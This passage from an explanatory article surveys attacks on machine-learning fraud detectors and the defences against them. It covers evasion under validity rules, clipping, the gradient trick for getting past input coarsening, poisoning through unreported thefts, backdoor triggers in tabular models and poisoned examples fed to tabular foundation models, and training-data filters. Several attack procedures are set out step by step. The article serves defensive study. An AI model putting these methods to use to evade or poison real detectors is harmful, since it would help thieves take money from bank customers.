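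The attack had more successes when it left the fixed features alone, probably because altering them had broken other rules. On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction reduced the number of successes. Following the rules raised the count from 0 to 93.7, but leaving the fixed features alone cut it to 4.3 and restored most of the lost performance. The researchers think this is because the IEEE-CIS model relies mainly on features that the attacker cannot change, while a loan applicant can alter details that matter a great deal to the loan model, such as the amount, the term and the stated income. The result depends on the researchers' cautious judgement of which features a fraudster could change, and some of the features are opaque.

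On Sparkov, PR-AUC under attack rises from 0.005 to 0.440 when the attack has to obey validity rules. Much of the original damage must therefore have come from impossible records, such as a payment made partly in one US state and partly in another. A bank's own software would not normally create such a record from a real payment, so the rules mostly stop an attack that no customer could carry out.

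Silva and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored their intrusion detector's robustness out of 100. Its worst-case score was 13 against attacks that produced valid records, but 73 against attacks that produced mostly invalid ones, because the scoring heavily discounted invalid records.

FraudBench is less informative about tree models because it tested XGBoost mainly with Square Attack, and only under the first two protocols. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did better than XGBoost when any record was allowed (0.109 against 0.037), but XGBoost did better after filtering (0.548 against 0.432). Neither comparison shows which model would better resist an attacker who follows the rules. XGBoost's results also depended on the attack. On the European card data, it kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which normally has no fixed limit on the size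 of its changes.

### Can extra rules help?

The best evidence for validity rules as a defence comes from an earlier study of the same Lending Club loans, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021). A standard gradient attack fooled a neural network on 22% of the applications, but none of the altered applications that fooled it was valid. Simonetto and colleagues then wrote a genetic search that keeps a population of altered applications, combines and mutates them, and retains those that best balance a low score, small changes and compliance with the rules. This search succeeded on 97.48% of applications against the neural network and 41.51% against a random forest.

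They then added rules of their own. Each rule created a new feature from two existing ones and required all three to stay consistent. The new feature equalled 1 if exactly one of the two was above average. Although the attacker knew about the rules, the attack's success rate fell to 80.43% against the neural network and 19.73% against the forest. Adding adversarial training lowered the rate against the forest to 0.77%.

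These reductions are useful, particularly for the forest, but they may not carry over to a real lender. A lender would calculate the extra feature itself from the submitted application, so an applicant who changed their stated income would automatically get a consistent record. The genetic search had to find the matching value by trial and error. An attack that recalculated the feature, as FraudBench's does with the instalment, would avoid this.

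Rules can also reject honest customers. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes a program that learns rules from combinations of values that never occur in the data. Up to 82% of the records from a standard gradient attack broke these rules, and making the records comply restored as much as 34% of a phishing detector's accuracy. But an attack that changed one influential feature at a time broke the rules in at most 10% of cases after ten steps, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack. When the researchers learned rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of ordinary test records in a network-intrusion dataset and 0.45% in a phishing dataset broke them. Rejecting genuine payments at those rates would add as many as 17,000 or 4,500 false declines to the invented bank's existing 4,990. Rules that follow from arithmetic avoid these false declines, since a correctly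 recorded payment cannot break them.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues had already concluded in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) that such constraints do not appear to make a classifier robust by themselves. A bank should still enforce the arithmetic rules, which take little effort and catch corrupted data, but it shouldn't count the attacks they reject as evidence that it is safe from evasion.

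### Clipping at three standard deviations

FraudBench also compared clipping with adversarial training on the neural network. The attack followed the rules and did not change fixed features, except on the European card data, which has no rules. The figures are PR-AUC under attack.

| Data | No defence | Clipping | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.580 |
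| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.453 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.577 |

Clipping did not help on any dataset, and it did considerable harm on Sparkov. The European card result is weak evidence either way, because the test set contains only about ten frauds.

Clipping could not do much good because the attack changes values by only 0.1 standard deviations, which almost never takes an ordinary value past a limit of three. It probably does harm because it removes real evidence of fraud. In the simple points model, a night-time purchase of the €400 phone scored 0.71. If the bank clips the amount at €300, the score falls to 0.67 without any effort from the thief. The score for a €2,000 laptop bought at the same hour also falls to 0.67, from 0.98.

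Clipping might work better against attacks that make large changes, but an attacker who knows the limit can stay inside it. FRAUD-RLA, the reinforcement-learning attack, got most of its payments past a neural network even though a rule rejected the most extreme values.

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules, most clearly on the loans. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the researchers trained the model on the same kind and strength of attack that they used in the test. *TabularBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, covers only defences of this type and describes them as the only reliable ones against evasion. Averaging several models was not an adequate substitute, as FraudBench's ensemble scored 0.794 on the European card data but 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and 0.093 on Sparkov.

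### How attackers got past coarsening

Researchers have tested coarsening and similar transformations mostly on images. The strongest version in *Feature Squeezing* reduced greyscale images of handwritten digits to pure black and white. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports an attack that checked, while running, whether the black-and-white version would still fool the classifier. The attack succeeded on every image, although the average change it needed rose from 1.38 to 3.86.

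More elaborate transformations seemed to work until *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which hide the direction in which an attacker should change an input but leave the model's weakness in place. Rounding payments to the nearest €50 hides that direction too, as do a decision tree's cut-offs.

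The way around it is to ignore the rounding when choosing a direction and include it when checking the result. If g is the cleaning step and f is the model, the payment x receives the score f(g(x)). Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker can use the approximation

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), where z = g(x).

They take a small step in that direction, put the new payment through the real cleaning step and repeat. If the cleaning is random, they average the gradient over many random draws.

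With these and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. One defence used a set of input transformations that included JPEG compression and coarser colours. The strongest of these had kept accuracy above 60% in its original tests, but accuracy fell to 0% under the new attack. Another defence combined adversarial training with a coarse encoding of each pixel. Its accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The coarse encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

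Simple transformations have continued to fail in later tests. In *DRIFT* (2025), adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to nearly zero for both JPEG compression and a defence that applies random transformations. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested an AI shopping agent that chooses a product from a picture of a web page, while an attacker alters the photo of a wrong product. With JPEG compression, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the defence, and on 8.3% when the attacker did.

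Diffusion purifiers do better. They add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it. The main one that Lin and colleagues tested fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, and a stronger setting fell from 89.2% to 80.8%. They lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points respectively. The test used only 60 attacked pages, and a better attack could reduce the figures further.

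One explanation, from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that blurring and compression alter an image so little that an attacker who ignores them still gets a nearly correct gradient, while diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. This suggests that rounding payment data lightly would be easy to work around, while rounding it heavily would discard details that help to identify fraud.

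A card thief who works by trial and error doesn't need to know the gradient or how the inputs are cleaned, because any approved payment has got past both the cleaning and the model. Coarsening the inputs only makes small adjustments useless, so the thief can still make large ones.

### A payment with nothing to clean

Suppose a criminal posing as a builder sends a customer of the invented bank a convincing email with new account details, and the customer transfers €900 for work on the roof. The customer logged in correctly on their usual phone, the amount is ordinary and every field is accurate, so input cleaning finds no broken rule to reject and no extreme value to clip.

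This type of crime, called authorised push payment fraud, cost £316m in the UK in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier and nearly half of all payment fraud losses, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) urges banks to look more closely at payments made with a valid login or the customer's approval.

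A €900 payment to a scammer posing as a builder and a €900 payment to a real builder can have identical records. If the records x and x′ are identical, then g(x) = g(x′) for any fixed cleaning step g, so the model gives both payments the same score. Clipping and coarsening can only increase the number of payments that look alike. If one in 500 such payments is a scam, blocking them all would stop 499 genuine payments for each fraud. To tell them apart, the bank needs information from outside the record, such as earlier complaints about the receiving account or a call to the builder on a number the customer already had.

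## Poisoning: corrupting the data a classifier learns from

If the customer who paid the fake builder never reports the scam, the bank keeps the €900 payment in its records as genuine and trains the next version of its classifier on it. Deliberately corrupting the training data, in this or any other way, is called poisoning. Cleaning live payments does not repair the damage, because the error is now in the model itself.

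### An attack with two levels

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for a set of records P that solves

min_P A(w*(D ∪ P)), with |P| ≤ εn,

where w*(D ∪ P) = argmin_w L(w; D ∪ P).

D is the bank's n honest records, ε is the small fraction that the attacker can add, and w is the model's weights. The lower line is ordinary training, in which the bank chooses the weights with the smallest error L on all its records, both honest and poisoned. In the upper line, the attacker chooses the poisoned records P to minimise A, which is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants. Wang and Luan add a condition that the poisoned records must look similar to honest ones.

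An attacker can only compare two sets of poisoning data exactly by training the bank's model on each, which requires the bank's data and training method. Attackers without these have to use a surrogate model or rules of thumb.

One way to tell poisoning from evasion is to give the same fraudulent payment to the model before and after retraining. If both versions approve it, the attacker has evaded the classifier. If only the retrained version approves it, and a model retrained without the attacker's records would have blocked it, the cause is poisoning.

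Label noise, or accidental mislabelling, can also harm a model. An investigator who clicks the wrong button creates the same kind of false record as an attacker. But accidental mistakes tend to be scattered across many kinds of payment, where correct records usually outnumber them, while an attacker can concentrate false records on one kind of payment.

### Fraud that the bank records as genuine

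An undetected fraud is hard to place in these categories. When the bank approves it, it is either a successful evasion or a fraud the model was never able to detect. It acts as poison once it enters the training set labelled genuine. Whether that counts as an attack on the training data depends on whether the thief intended it, but the effect on the model is the same either way. These errors also differ from ordinary noise because they are concentrated among the kinds of fraud the classifier already detects poorly.

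Suppose 50 recent payments at the invented bank share an unusual combination of amount, shop and hour, and 30 of them are fraudulent. With correct labels, the model learns a fraud rate of 60% for such payments. If customers have reported only 6 of the frauds when the bank retrains, the other 24 are labelled legitimate and the model learns a rate of 12%. Those 24 wrong labels are a tiny fraction of a million records, but with a threshold of 0.5 they could change the decision on every payment of this kind.

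A false label has the most effect when the payment's score is near the threshold. If the model gave a fraudulent payment a score of 0.05, training on it with the label "genuine" mostly confirms what the model already learned. If the score was 0.45, the false label lowers the scores of similar payments, and a slightly larger purchase that used to score 0.52 may now pass. A thief could therefore increase the amounts step by step.

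Frauds that are never reported do lasting damage, while the bank can undo the damage from late reports by correcting the old labels and retraining. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that poisoned records can enter a retraining batch before anyone notices them, and that the labels a bank would use to check its model contain the same errors. If the bank tests the new model on last week's payments, approving an unreported fraud counts as a correct decision. Waiting longer for reports would give the bank better labels but a more outdated model.

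### Three aims

Some attackers want to make the classifier worse in general, in which case A in the formula would be the model's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with this aim. An outsider might corrupt a mail provider's training data by mass-reporting honest messages as spam. Customers could do the same to a bank by disputing payments they really made. False disputes could have a large effect because fraud labels are scarce. At the invented bank, 200 false disputes would make up 9% of the fraud labels, whereas 200 frauds recorded as genuine would make up 0.02% of the genuine labels. However, each dispute comes from an identified customer, and the bank may investigate it. A thief also gains little from a classifier that declines more payments, unless the bank responds by loosening it.

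Errors on chosen cases are more useful to a thief, who wants the model to approve particular frauds and has no reason to change its other decisions. Here A would be the score that the retrained model gives to those frauds. The thief corrupts the training data through undisputed payments, which are thefts that the customer doesn't notice or report.

A thief may also want a backdoor, which lets through only the frauds that carry a trigger. The attacker's objective, A, then has to combine the scores of those frauds with the model's ordinary accuracy, since a visible loss of accuracy might lead the bank to investigate. People who control new accounts could create a backdoor by making honest payments that share a rare combination of features, which the bank would correctly label genuine. Later frauds would use the same combination as their trigger. This is called clean-label poisoning because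 every label is true, unlike in dirty-label poisoning, where some are false.

### The Milan experiments

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have tested the route through unreported theft. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated a thief who steals from online bank accounts and takes more after each retraining. They used about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank. The genuine transfers were real, but the researchers had to simulate most of the frauds. The attack repeats a cycle:

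1. The thief, who has stolen the login details of thirty customers or put malware on their devices, observes their past transfers.
2. The thief drafts transfers with amounts and times that fit each customer's habits, and tests them on a surrogate model. If the surrogate flags a transfer, the thief lowers the amount and tries again.
3. The thief submits the transfers that pass. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank protects that customer from then on. If it approves one, the transfer enters the training data as genuine.
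4. The bank retrains, after one week or two, and the thief starts again with larger or more frequent transfers.

This test is more realistic than most because the thief never sets a label directly and cannot edit the aggregated features. Paladini and colleagues gave the thief three levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the thief knew nothing about the detector but had the customers' past transfers and an older set of real transfers for training the surrogate. At the middle level, the thief also knew the detector's features and how often the bank retrained it. At the highest level, the thief had an exact copy of the detector.

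The table shows the money stolen over two months with retraining every two weeks, averaged over a cautious, a medium and a greedy strategy. The number after the slash is the amount stolen when the bank used the countermeasure described below.

| Detector | Thief knows nothing about it | Thief has an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | €291,000 / €25,000 | €920,000 / €247,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 / €114,000 | €502,000 / €326,000 |
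| Logistic regression | €256,000 / €63,000 | €673,000 / €295,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 / €1,000 | €424,000 / €102,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 / €4,000 | €294,000 / €89,000 |
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | €53,000 / €49,000 | €274,000 / €207,000 |

Against a thief with limited knowledge, the undefended detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the customers, but often only after several thefts. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule did not consistently help the thief. Having an exact copy of the detector helped a great deal, because the thief could check every transfer in advance and submit only those certain to pass. The random forest resisted better than the neural network, as it had against FRAUD-RLA.

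These detectors already flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers as fraud, compared with 0.5% at the invented bank. A bank that tolerated fewer false alarms would probably have caught less of the attack.

The experiments are good evidence that a patient thief can take more and more from the same accounts, but weaker evidence that corrupted training is the main reason. The thief's approved transfers made up only about 0.01% to 0.04% of the data, or roughly 50 to 200 transfers. They also raised the averages and totals recorded in the customers' histories, so a larger transfer could look normal even to a model that had never retrained. Paladini and colleagues do not report a run in which the bank retrained without the thief's transfers, which would have separated the two effects. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks usually made no substantial difference, although it nearly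 doubled the bank's losses with the neural network when the thief had an exact copy of the model.

The simulation also leaves out customer complaints, so only the detector can stop the thefts, even in the worst case, where the thief takes €1,029,231 from thirty people, or about €34,000 each. But in the card system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, operators had blocked most of the affected cards within ten days.

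*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis at the same university, reports even larger sums. Ventura built on an earlier version of Monti's attack by combining several models into one surrogate and controlling more features of each transfer. With an exact copy of the detector and a cautious strategy, the simulated thief took between €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from fifteen customers in eight weeks using transfers within Italy, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 using transfers abroad, which look more suspicious. When the thief had partial knowledge, the detection rate was between 0% and 50%, whereas it had always exceeded 58% for Monti's attack. Ventura also found that raising the amounts worked better than raising the number of transfers.

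The top figure comes to more than €160,000 per customer. Ventura's thief can use malware that alters web pages in the victim's browser. This might hide some transfers for a while, but it's hard to believe that fifteen people would all overlook losses that large. The smaller sums in Paladini and colleagues' table are a better guide to what might happen at a bank.

### The Milan countermeasure

Paladini and colleagues' countermeasure is a form of adversarial training. A thief can match a customer's usual amounts and hours, but the money has to go to a different account and often leaves from a different connection. At each retraining, the bank therefore picks some genuine transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and replaces details such as the recipient's account and the IP address. It tests these artificial frauds on a preliminary version of the model and keeps those that the model classifies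 as genuine. It then substitutes them for the originals in the training set, labels them "fraud", and trains the final model.

The countermeasure reduced average losses with every detector, but by very different amounts. With it in place, XGBoost almost completely stopped a thief who had no copy of the model. The random forest with an anomaly detector benefited least, and under one strategy the thief took 32% more from it than before. The countermeasure works mainly by catching the first attempt on each account, and thieves who got past that attempt could often keep increasing their takings.

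False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. The same proportional rise would add between 667 and 4,128 false declines to the invented bank's 4,990. The method also assumes that the bank's initial training set contains none of the attacker's transfers. The best-informed thief could test transfers against the defended model but did not otherwise change tactics. Paladini and colleagues leave attacks designed around the countermeasure to future work.

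They also tried removing unusual records from the training set, which gave no consistent benefit because the thief's transfers resembled the customers' own.

### Backdoors in tabular models

In backdoor research, the attacker has much more freedom. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, studied neural networks designed for tables of data, along with XGBoost. Their four main datasets included one of loans. In the simplest attack, they chose one feature and, in some training records, set it to a trigger value that exceeded its maximum by 10% of its range. They also changed those records' labels to the class they wanted. Poisoning 3% of the records was enough, in nearly every case, to make the model assign that class to almost all records with the trigger, and accuracy on other records hardly changed.

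A check for impossible values would catch that trigger, so Pleiter and colleagues also tried setting three features to their most common values, in a combination that no clean record contained. This attack also needed to poison up to 3% of the data, and it worked nearly every time on most models. The results on one dataset, of simulated particle collisions, overstate how well the method works, because those three values already led an unpoisoned model to predict the attacker's class in most cases.

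A clean-label version of the attack adds the trigger only to records that already belong to the attacker's target class. With an out-of-range value as the trigger, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments, but it usually needed more poisoned records than the version that also changes labels. Against one of the neural networks trained on the forest-cover data, it needed 121 instead of 37.

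*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes a newer attack that makes better use of categorical features such as job type. The attack converts each category into a number based on how common it is, then uses a model's gradient to find a single set of shifts that moves records towards the attacker's class while keeping their values close to common ones. It then converts the numbers back into categories, so whoever trains on the data sees an ordinary table. The attack got past several filters and other defences.

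One of their five datasets was the public European card data. With 1% of the training records poisoned, the four models they tested assigned the attacker's chosen class to at least 99.7% of records with the trigger. When that class was "genuine", which is what a thief would want, the success rate is weak evidence that the attack worked, because they calculate it over all records with the trigger, not just frauds. Since 99.8% of the records in this dataset are genuine to begin with, a model with no backdoor could score almost as high.

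When the chosen class was "fraud", the high success rate does show that the backdoor worked, but this backdoor blocks honest payments. The poisoning would also be easy to notice, because if 1% of the records are false frauds and only 0.17% are real ones, the false frauds outnumber the real ones by nearly six to one. Because the dataset's features are scrambled, nobody can tell whether a customer could produce the trigger with a real payment.

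Other results from Tajalli and colleagues indicate how much an attacker needs to know. A trigger they designed on one neural network worked equally well on XGBoost. Seeing 10% of the data was enough to design an effective trigger for the large datasets, though success on the smallest dataset fell to between 52% and 83%. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models automatically. The backdoor worked on 97% to 100% of records, and the service gave no warning.

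Regular retraining may weaken a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in customers' behaviour by altering a quarter of the columns in a quarter of the training records, then retrained the models. On two datasets, the attack's success rate against one neural network fell to 19% and 24%, but against another it stayed at 99% and 92%. A bank would therefore need to test its own model before relying on retraining as a defence.

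### Poisoning the examples supplied at prediction time

Some newer models don't need retraining. A tabular foundation model, for example, learns from many tables in advance. A bank would give it labelled payments, called the context, along with the new payment, and the model would infer the pattern from those examples. The weights never change, but anyone who can alter the context can influence the prediction.

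Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on network traffic. The models had to separate attacks from harmless connections, using a context of 2,000 examples, half of each kind. The researchers added a trigger to a few examples and labelled those examples harmless. On one dataset, ten poisoned examples made TabPFN-2.5 classify 96% of the attacks carrying the trigger as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. On the other dataset, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. Accuracy on traffic without the trigger hardly changed.

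False labels without a trigger did far less damage. On the first dataset, mislabelling attacks as harmless at a rate of 5% left both models at least 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2%. These results suggest that when errors are scattered rather than concentrated on a trigger, an attacker would need a great deal of false data to reduce overall accuracy.

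Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only choose which real, correctly labelled examples went into the context. They filled up to 20% of it with examples that closely resembled the opposite class, and accuracy showed no consistent decline. They caution that other ways of choosing examples might do more harm. XGBoost let through none of the attacks with the trigger, but only because Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean data as a control. Pleiter and colleagues' results show that poisoned training data can put a backdoor in XGBoost too.

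One version of the trigger set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above average. Clipping at three standard deviations, which did not help against evasion in FraudBench, would remove that signal. Other versions used smaller shifts, starting at a quarter of a standard deviation, which could stay within that limit.

The number of poisoned payments a thief would need depends on how the bank chooses its examples. Suppose the invented bank drew 1,000 frauds and 1,000 genuine payments at random from its million records. A thief would need about 9,980 poisoned payments among the 998,000 genuine ones to get ten into the context on average. If the bank instead used its latest 1,000 undisputed payments, ten well-timed payments could be enough. The poison would take effect immediately, but the bank could remove it just as quickly by replacing the examples.

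### What an outsider would need

| Attack | Access that the researchers assumed | Main obstacle at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Growing thefts (Paladini and colleagues) | Control of thirty customers' accounts, their past transfers, and other real transfers for the surrogate | Customers must fail to report thefts for weeks |
| Dirty-label backdoor (Pleiter and colleagues; Tajalli and colleagues) | Power to edit features and labels, often in 1% to 3% of the training data | The bank assigns the labels and calculates the aggregated features |
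| Clean-label backdoor (Pleiter and colleagues) | Power to add a trigger to correctly labelled records | The trigger must be something a customer can set, in many undisputed payments |
| Poisoned context (Nassiri and colleagues) | Power to edit ten of 2,000 labelled examples | The thief must influence which payments the bank selects |

The amount of data required is itself a serious obstacle. One per cent of the invented bank's records is 10,000 payments, five times the number of frauds it sees. An organised group could conceivably make that many small purchases, but if the trigger depended on the cards' histories, the group would have to control those too.

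*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of security in financial AI, likewise notes that attacks on features and labels require access to earlier stages of the data pipeline. It also warns that slowly injecting poisoned data into credit or fraud models that retrain regularly could shift their thresholds while overall accuracy seems stable. A thief outside the bank has to attempt this through payments and disputes. An employee, a data supplier or a company that trains the model for the bank may be able to edit the records directly, which would make the assumptions of the backdoor studies much easier to meet.

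## Data sanitisation: filtering the training set

A bank can't stop thieves from adding payments to its records, but it can choose which records to train on. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) traces the term "data sanitization" in machine learning to 2008, when Cretu and colleagues used the date of each record to find attacks. They assumed that an attack affects only short stretches of a long training period. Most methods since then have ignored dates and looked for records that are unlike the others. A poisoned record that closely resembled the legitimate ones would hardly change the model, so the attacker presumably has to make it different.

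The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fit an anomaly detector to all the records, honest and poisoned together, because the bank doesn't know which are which.
2. Give every record an anomaly score s(x, y), where x is its features and y its label.
3. Drop the most anomalous share of each class, meaning every record whose anomaly score is at or above a threshold τ_y.
4. Train the model on the records that remain, D_san = {(x, y) ∈ D : s(x, y) < τ_y}.

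Koh and colleagues removed 5% of each class in their experiments, where the attacker could add records equal to at most 3% of the data. At the invented bank, removing 5% of each class would discard 49,900 genuine payments and 100 frauds. The bank has to choose the percentage to remove in advance, and it loses those records whether or not anyone has attacked.

### Five anomaly scores

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, which differ only in how they calculate the anomaly score.

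- Distance to the class centre: s = ‖x − μ_y‖, where μ_y is the average of all records with the label y. This limits how extreme a poisoned record can be. Without a limit, a single record can sometimes change a model by any amount.
- Distance along the line between the centres: s = |(μ₁ − μ₀) · (x − μ_y)|, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the centres of the fraud and genuine classes. This measures only the direction that separates the two classes, so differences in irrelevant features don't drown it out.
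- Training loss: s = ℓ(w; x, y), the error that a preliminary model w, trained on all the data, makes on the record. The idea is similar, but here the model learns which direction matters.
- Distance from a low-dimensional subspace: s = ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where the columns of V are the few main directions in which the records vary. Many features rise and fall together, such as the number of payments on a card over seven days and over thirty. The anomaly score is whatever part of the record these shared patterns can't account for.
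- Distance to the nearest neighbours: s is the distance from x to its k-th nearest record. Koh and colleagues used k = 5.

### Ten payments, one of them poisoned

Suppose each payment has two features, the amount in hundreds of euros and the number of payments on the card that day. The bank has five legitimate payments, at (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3), and four reported frauds, at (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7) and (9, 9). The tenth payment, at (8, 8), is a fraud that the cardholder never reported, so the bank has labelled it genuine. The bank drops a fifth of each class, rounded down, so it removes one of the six payments labelled genuine and none of the four labelled fraud.

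The centre of the six is (3, 3) and the centre of the frauds is (8, 8). The poisoned payment is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 from the centre of its labelled class, and its anomaly score along the line between the centres is (5, 5) · (5, 5) = 50. A logistic regression trained on all ten payments gives it a fraud probability of about 0.81, so its loss under the label "genuine" is −ln(0.19), or about 1.6. Of the last two columns, the first uses a one-dimensional subspace, here the diagonal, and the second uses the second-nearest neighbour.

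| Payment labelled genuine | To class centre | Along the line | Loss | From the subspace | To second neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.8 | 20 | 0.00 | 0 | 2.0 |
| (1, 3) | 2.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| (2, 2) | 1.4 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.4 |
| (3, 1) | 2.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 2.0 |
| (8, 8), poisoned | 7.1 | 50 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

The first three filters drop the poisoned payment. The other two drop an honest one, because they ignore labels when they calculate the anomaly score. The poisoned payment's features are normal for a fraud, and only its label is wrong. If the neighbour filter compared each payment only with others with the same label, the poisoned payment's second-nearest neighbour would be 8.5 away and the filter would drop it.

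The example is easy because it has only one false label. In the earlier case of 50 similar payments, 24 were unreported frauds and only 6 were reported frauds, so the model learned a fraud rate of 12% for the whole group. An unreported fraud then has a loss of −ln(0.88), or 0.13, while a reported one has a loss of −ln(0.12), or 2.1, so a loss filter would drop the reported frauds first, even though their labels are correct.

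### What the simple filters stop

Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried could evade the filters. Their main test was a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails, which misclassified 2.9% of new messages. The most popular attacks at the time used gradients to move poisoned records to wherever they did the most harm. The filters would have easily caught such records, so Koh and colleagues modified the attack to keep its records within the limits of the two centre-based filters. Even then, adding 3% poisoned data never raised the error rate above 10%. Another earlier attack raised the error rate to 10.0% against the loss filter. Adding real messages with false labels did much less damage than the attacks that Koh and colleagues designed.

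An error rate of 10% is still more than three times the original rate, so "stopped" overstates the result. But the filters clearly make careless poisoning less effective, and attacks built to pass them raised the error rate to 24%.

Fraud data is harder to filter than these results suggest. A thief's payment is labelled genuine in the training set only if the live classifier approved it and nobody complained, so it has already passed one test for looking normal. This is why removing unusual records gave no consistent benefit in the Milan experiments.

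### Testing the effect of new data

Instead of asking whether a record looks odd, a defender can measure what it does to the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this in their 2008 work on spam filters, under the name Reject On Negative Impact. They drew a training set T of 20 messages and a validation set V of 50, and repeated this five times. For each new message q, they calculated

impact(q) = average over the five trials of [errors on V after training on T and q − errors on V after training on T alone],

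and rejected the message if the impact was too high.

They tested it on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, in which a spam message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. Each attack message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, whereas no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 additional misjudgements. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. The experiment was small, but the result was useful because dictionary messages could make the filter unusable when they made up only 1% of the training data.

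The test failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker fills spam with words from one message to stop the victim from receiving that message. The damage appears only when the message arrives, and the message isn't in the validation set.

A bank faces the same difficulty because one payment among a million has no measurable effect, so it would have to test payments in batches, such as a day's payments or everything from one supplier. Suppose a poisoned batch makes the model approve 24 more frauds in a validation set of a million payments. Accuracy falls by 0.0024 percentage points, too little to notice. If those frauds are also unreported in the validation set, accuracy appears to rise. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of payment would make the damage easier to detect, but only if the labels are correct. The method is better suited to finding data that makes the whole classifier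 worse, such as false disputes or a corrupted data feed.

### Traces inside a neural network

A backdoor trigger can be too small to make a record look unusual and still have a large effect inside a neural network, because the network learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's class. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry used this to find poisoned images. The method, which *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies to models of program code, starts by training a network on the unfiltered data. For each record, the defender takes the network's internal representation R(x), a list of numbers from one of its later layers, and subtracts the average for that label, R̄_y. The defender then finds the direction v in which the representations of that class vary most, and calculates

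s(x) = [(R(x) − R̄_y) · v]².

If there is a backdoor, the poisoned records tend to lie far out in this direction. The defender removes the records with the highest anomaly scores and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. Filtering often removed all the poisoned images, and brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's.

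Later methods refine the same idea. Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups by their representations and removes the smaller one. SPECTRE first estimates the normal variation in a way that outliers can't easily distort. The results depend heavily on the attack. In tests in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), activation clustering cut the success rate of one backdoor from 91% to 4%, but another only from 90% to 89%. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

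Some poisoning attacks use no trigger and aim to change the model's answer for one particular input. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest set of poisoned images that such an attack needed. The attack needed only 8% of the 500 poisoned images when they trained a network from scratch, but about 90% when they retrained only its last layer. The needed images did not have the highest losses, so a loss filter removed many clean images and left the attack working. Their method, EPIC, calculates how each image would change the model and repeatedly drops those whose effect is unlike that of any other image in the class.

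Han and colleagues found that, with training from scratch, EPIC removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 images and cut the attack's success rate from between 75% and 100% to between 5% and 10%. It caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. This result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that only a few poisoned images matter, but it makes EPIC a poor way to identify an attacker's records.

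Random forests and boosted trees, which many banks use, have no internal layers of this kind. A bank could train a neural network just to filter the data, but a backdoor that the network didn't learn might still work on the trees.

### Comparing records with a verified set

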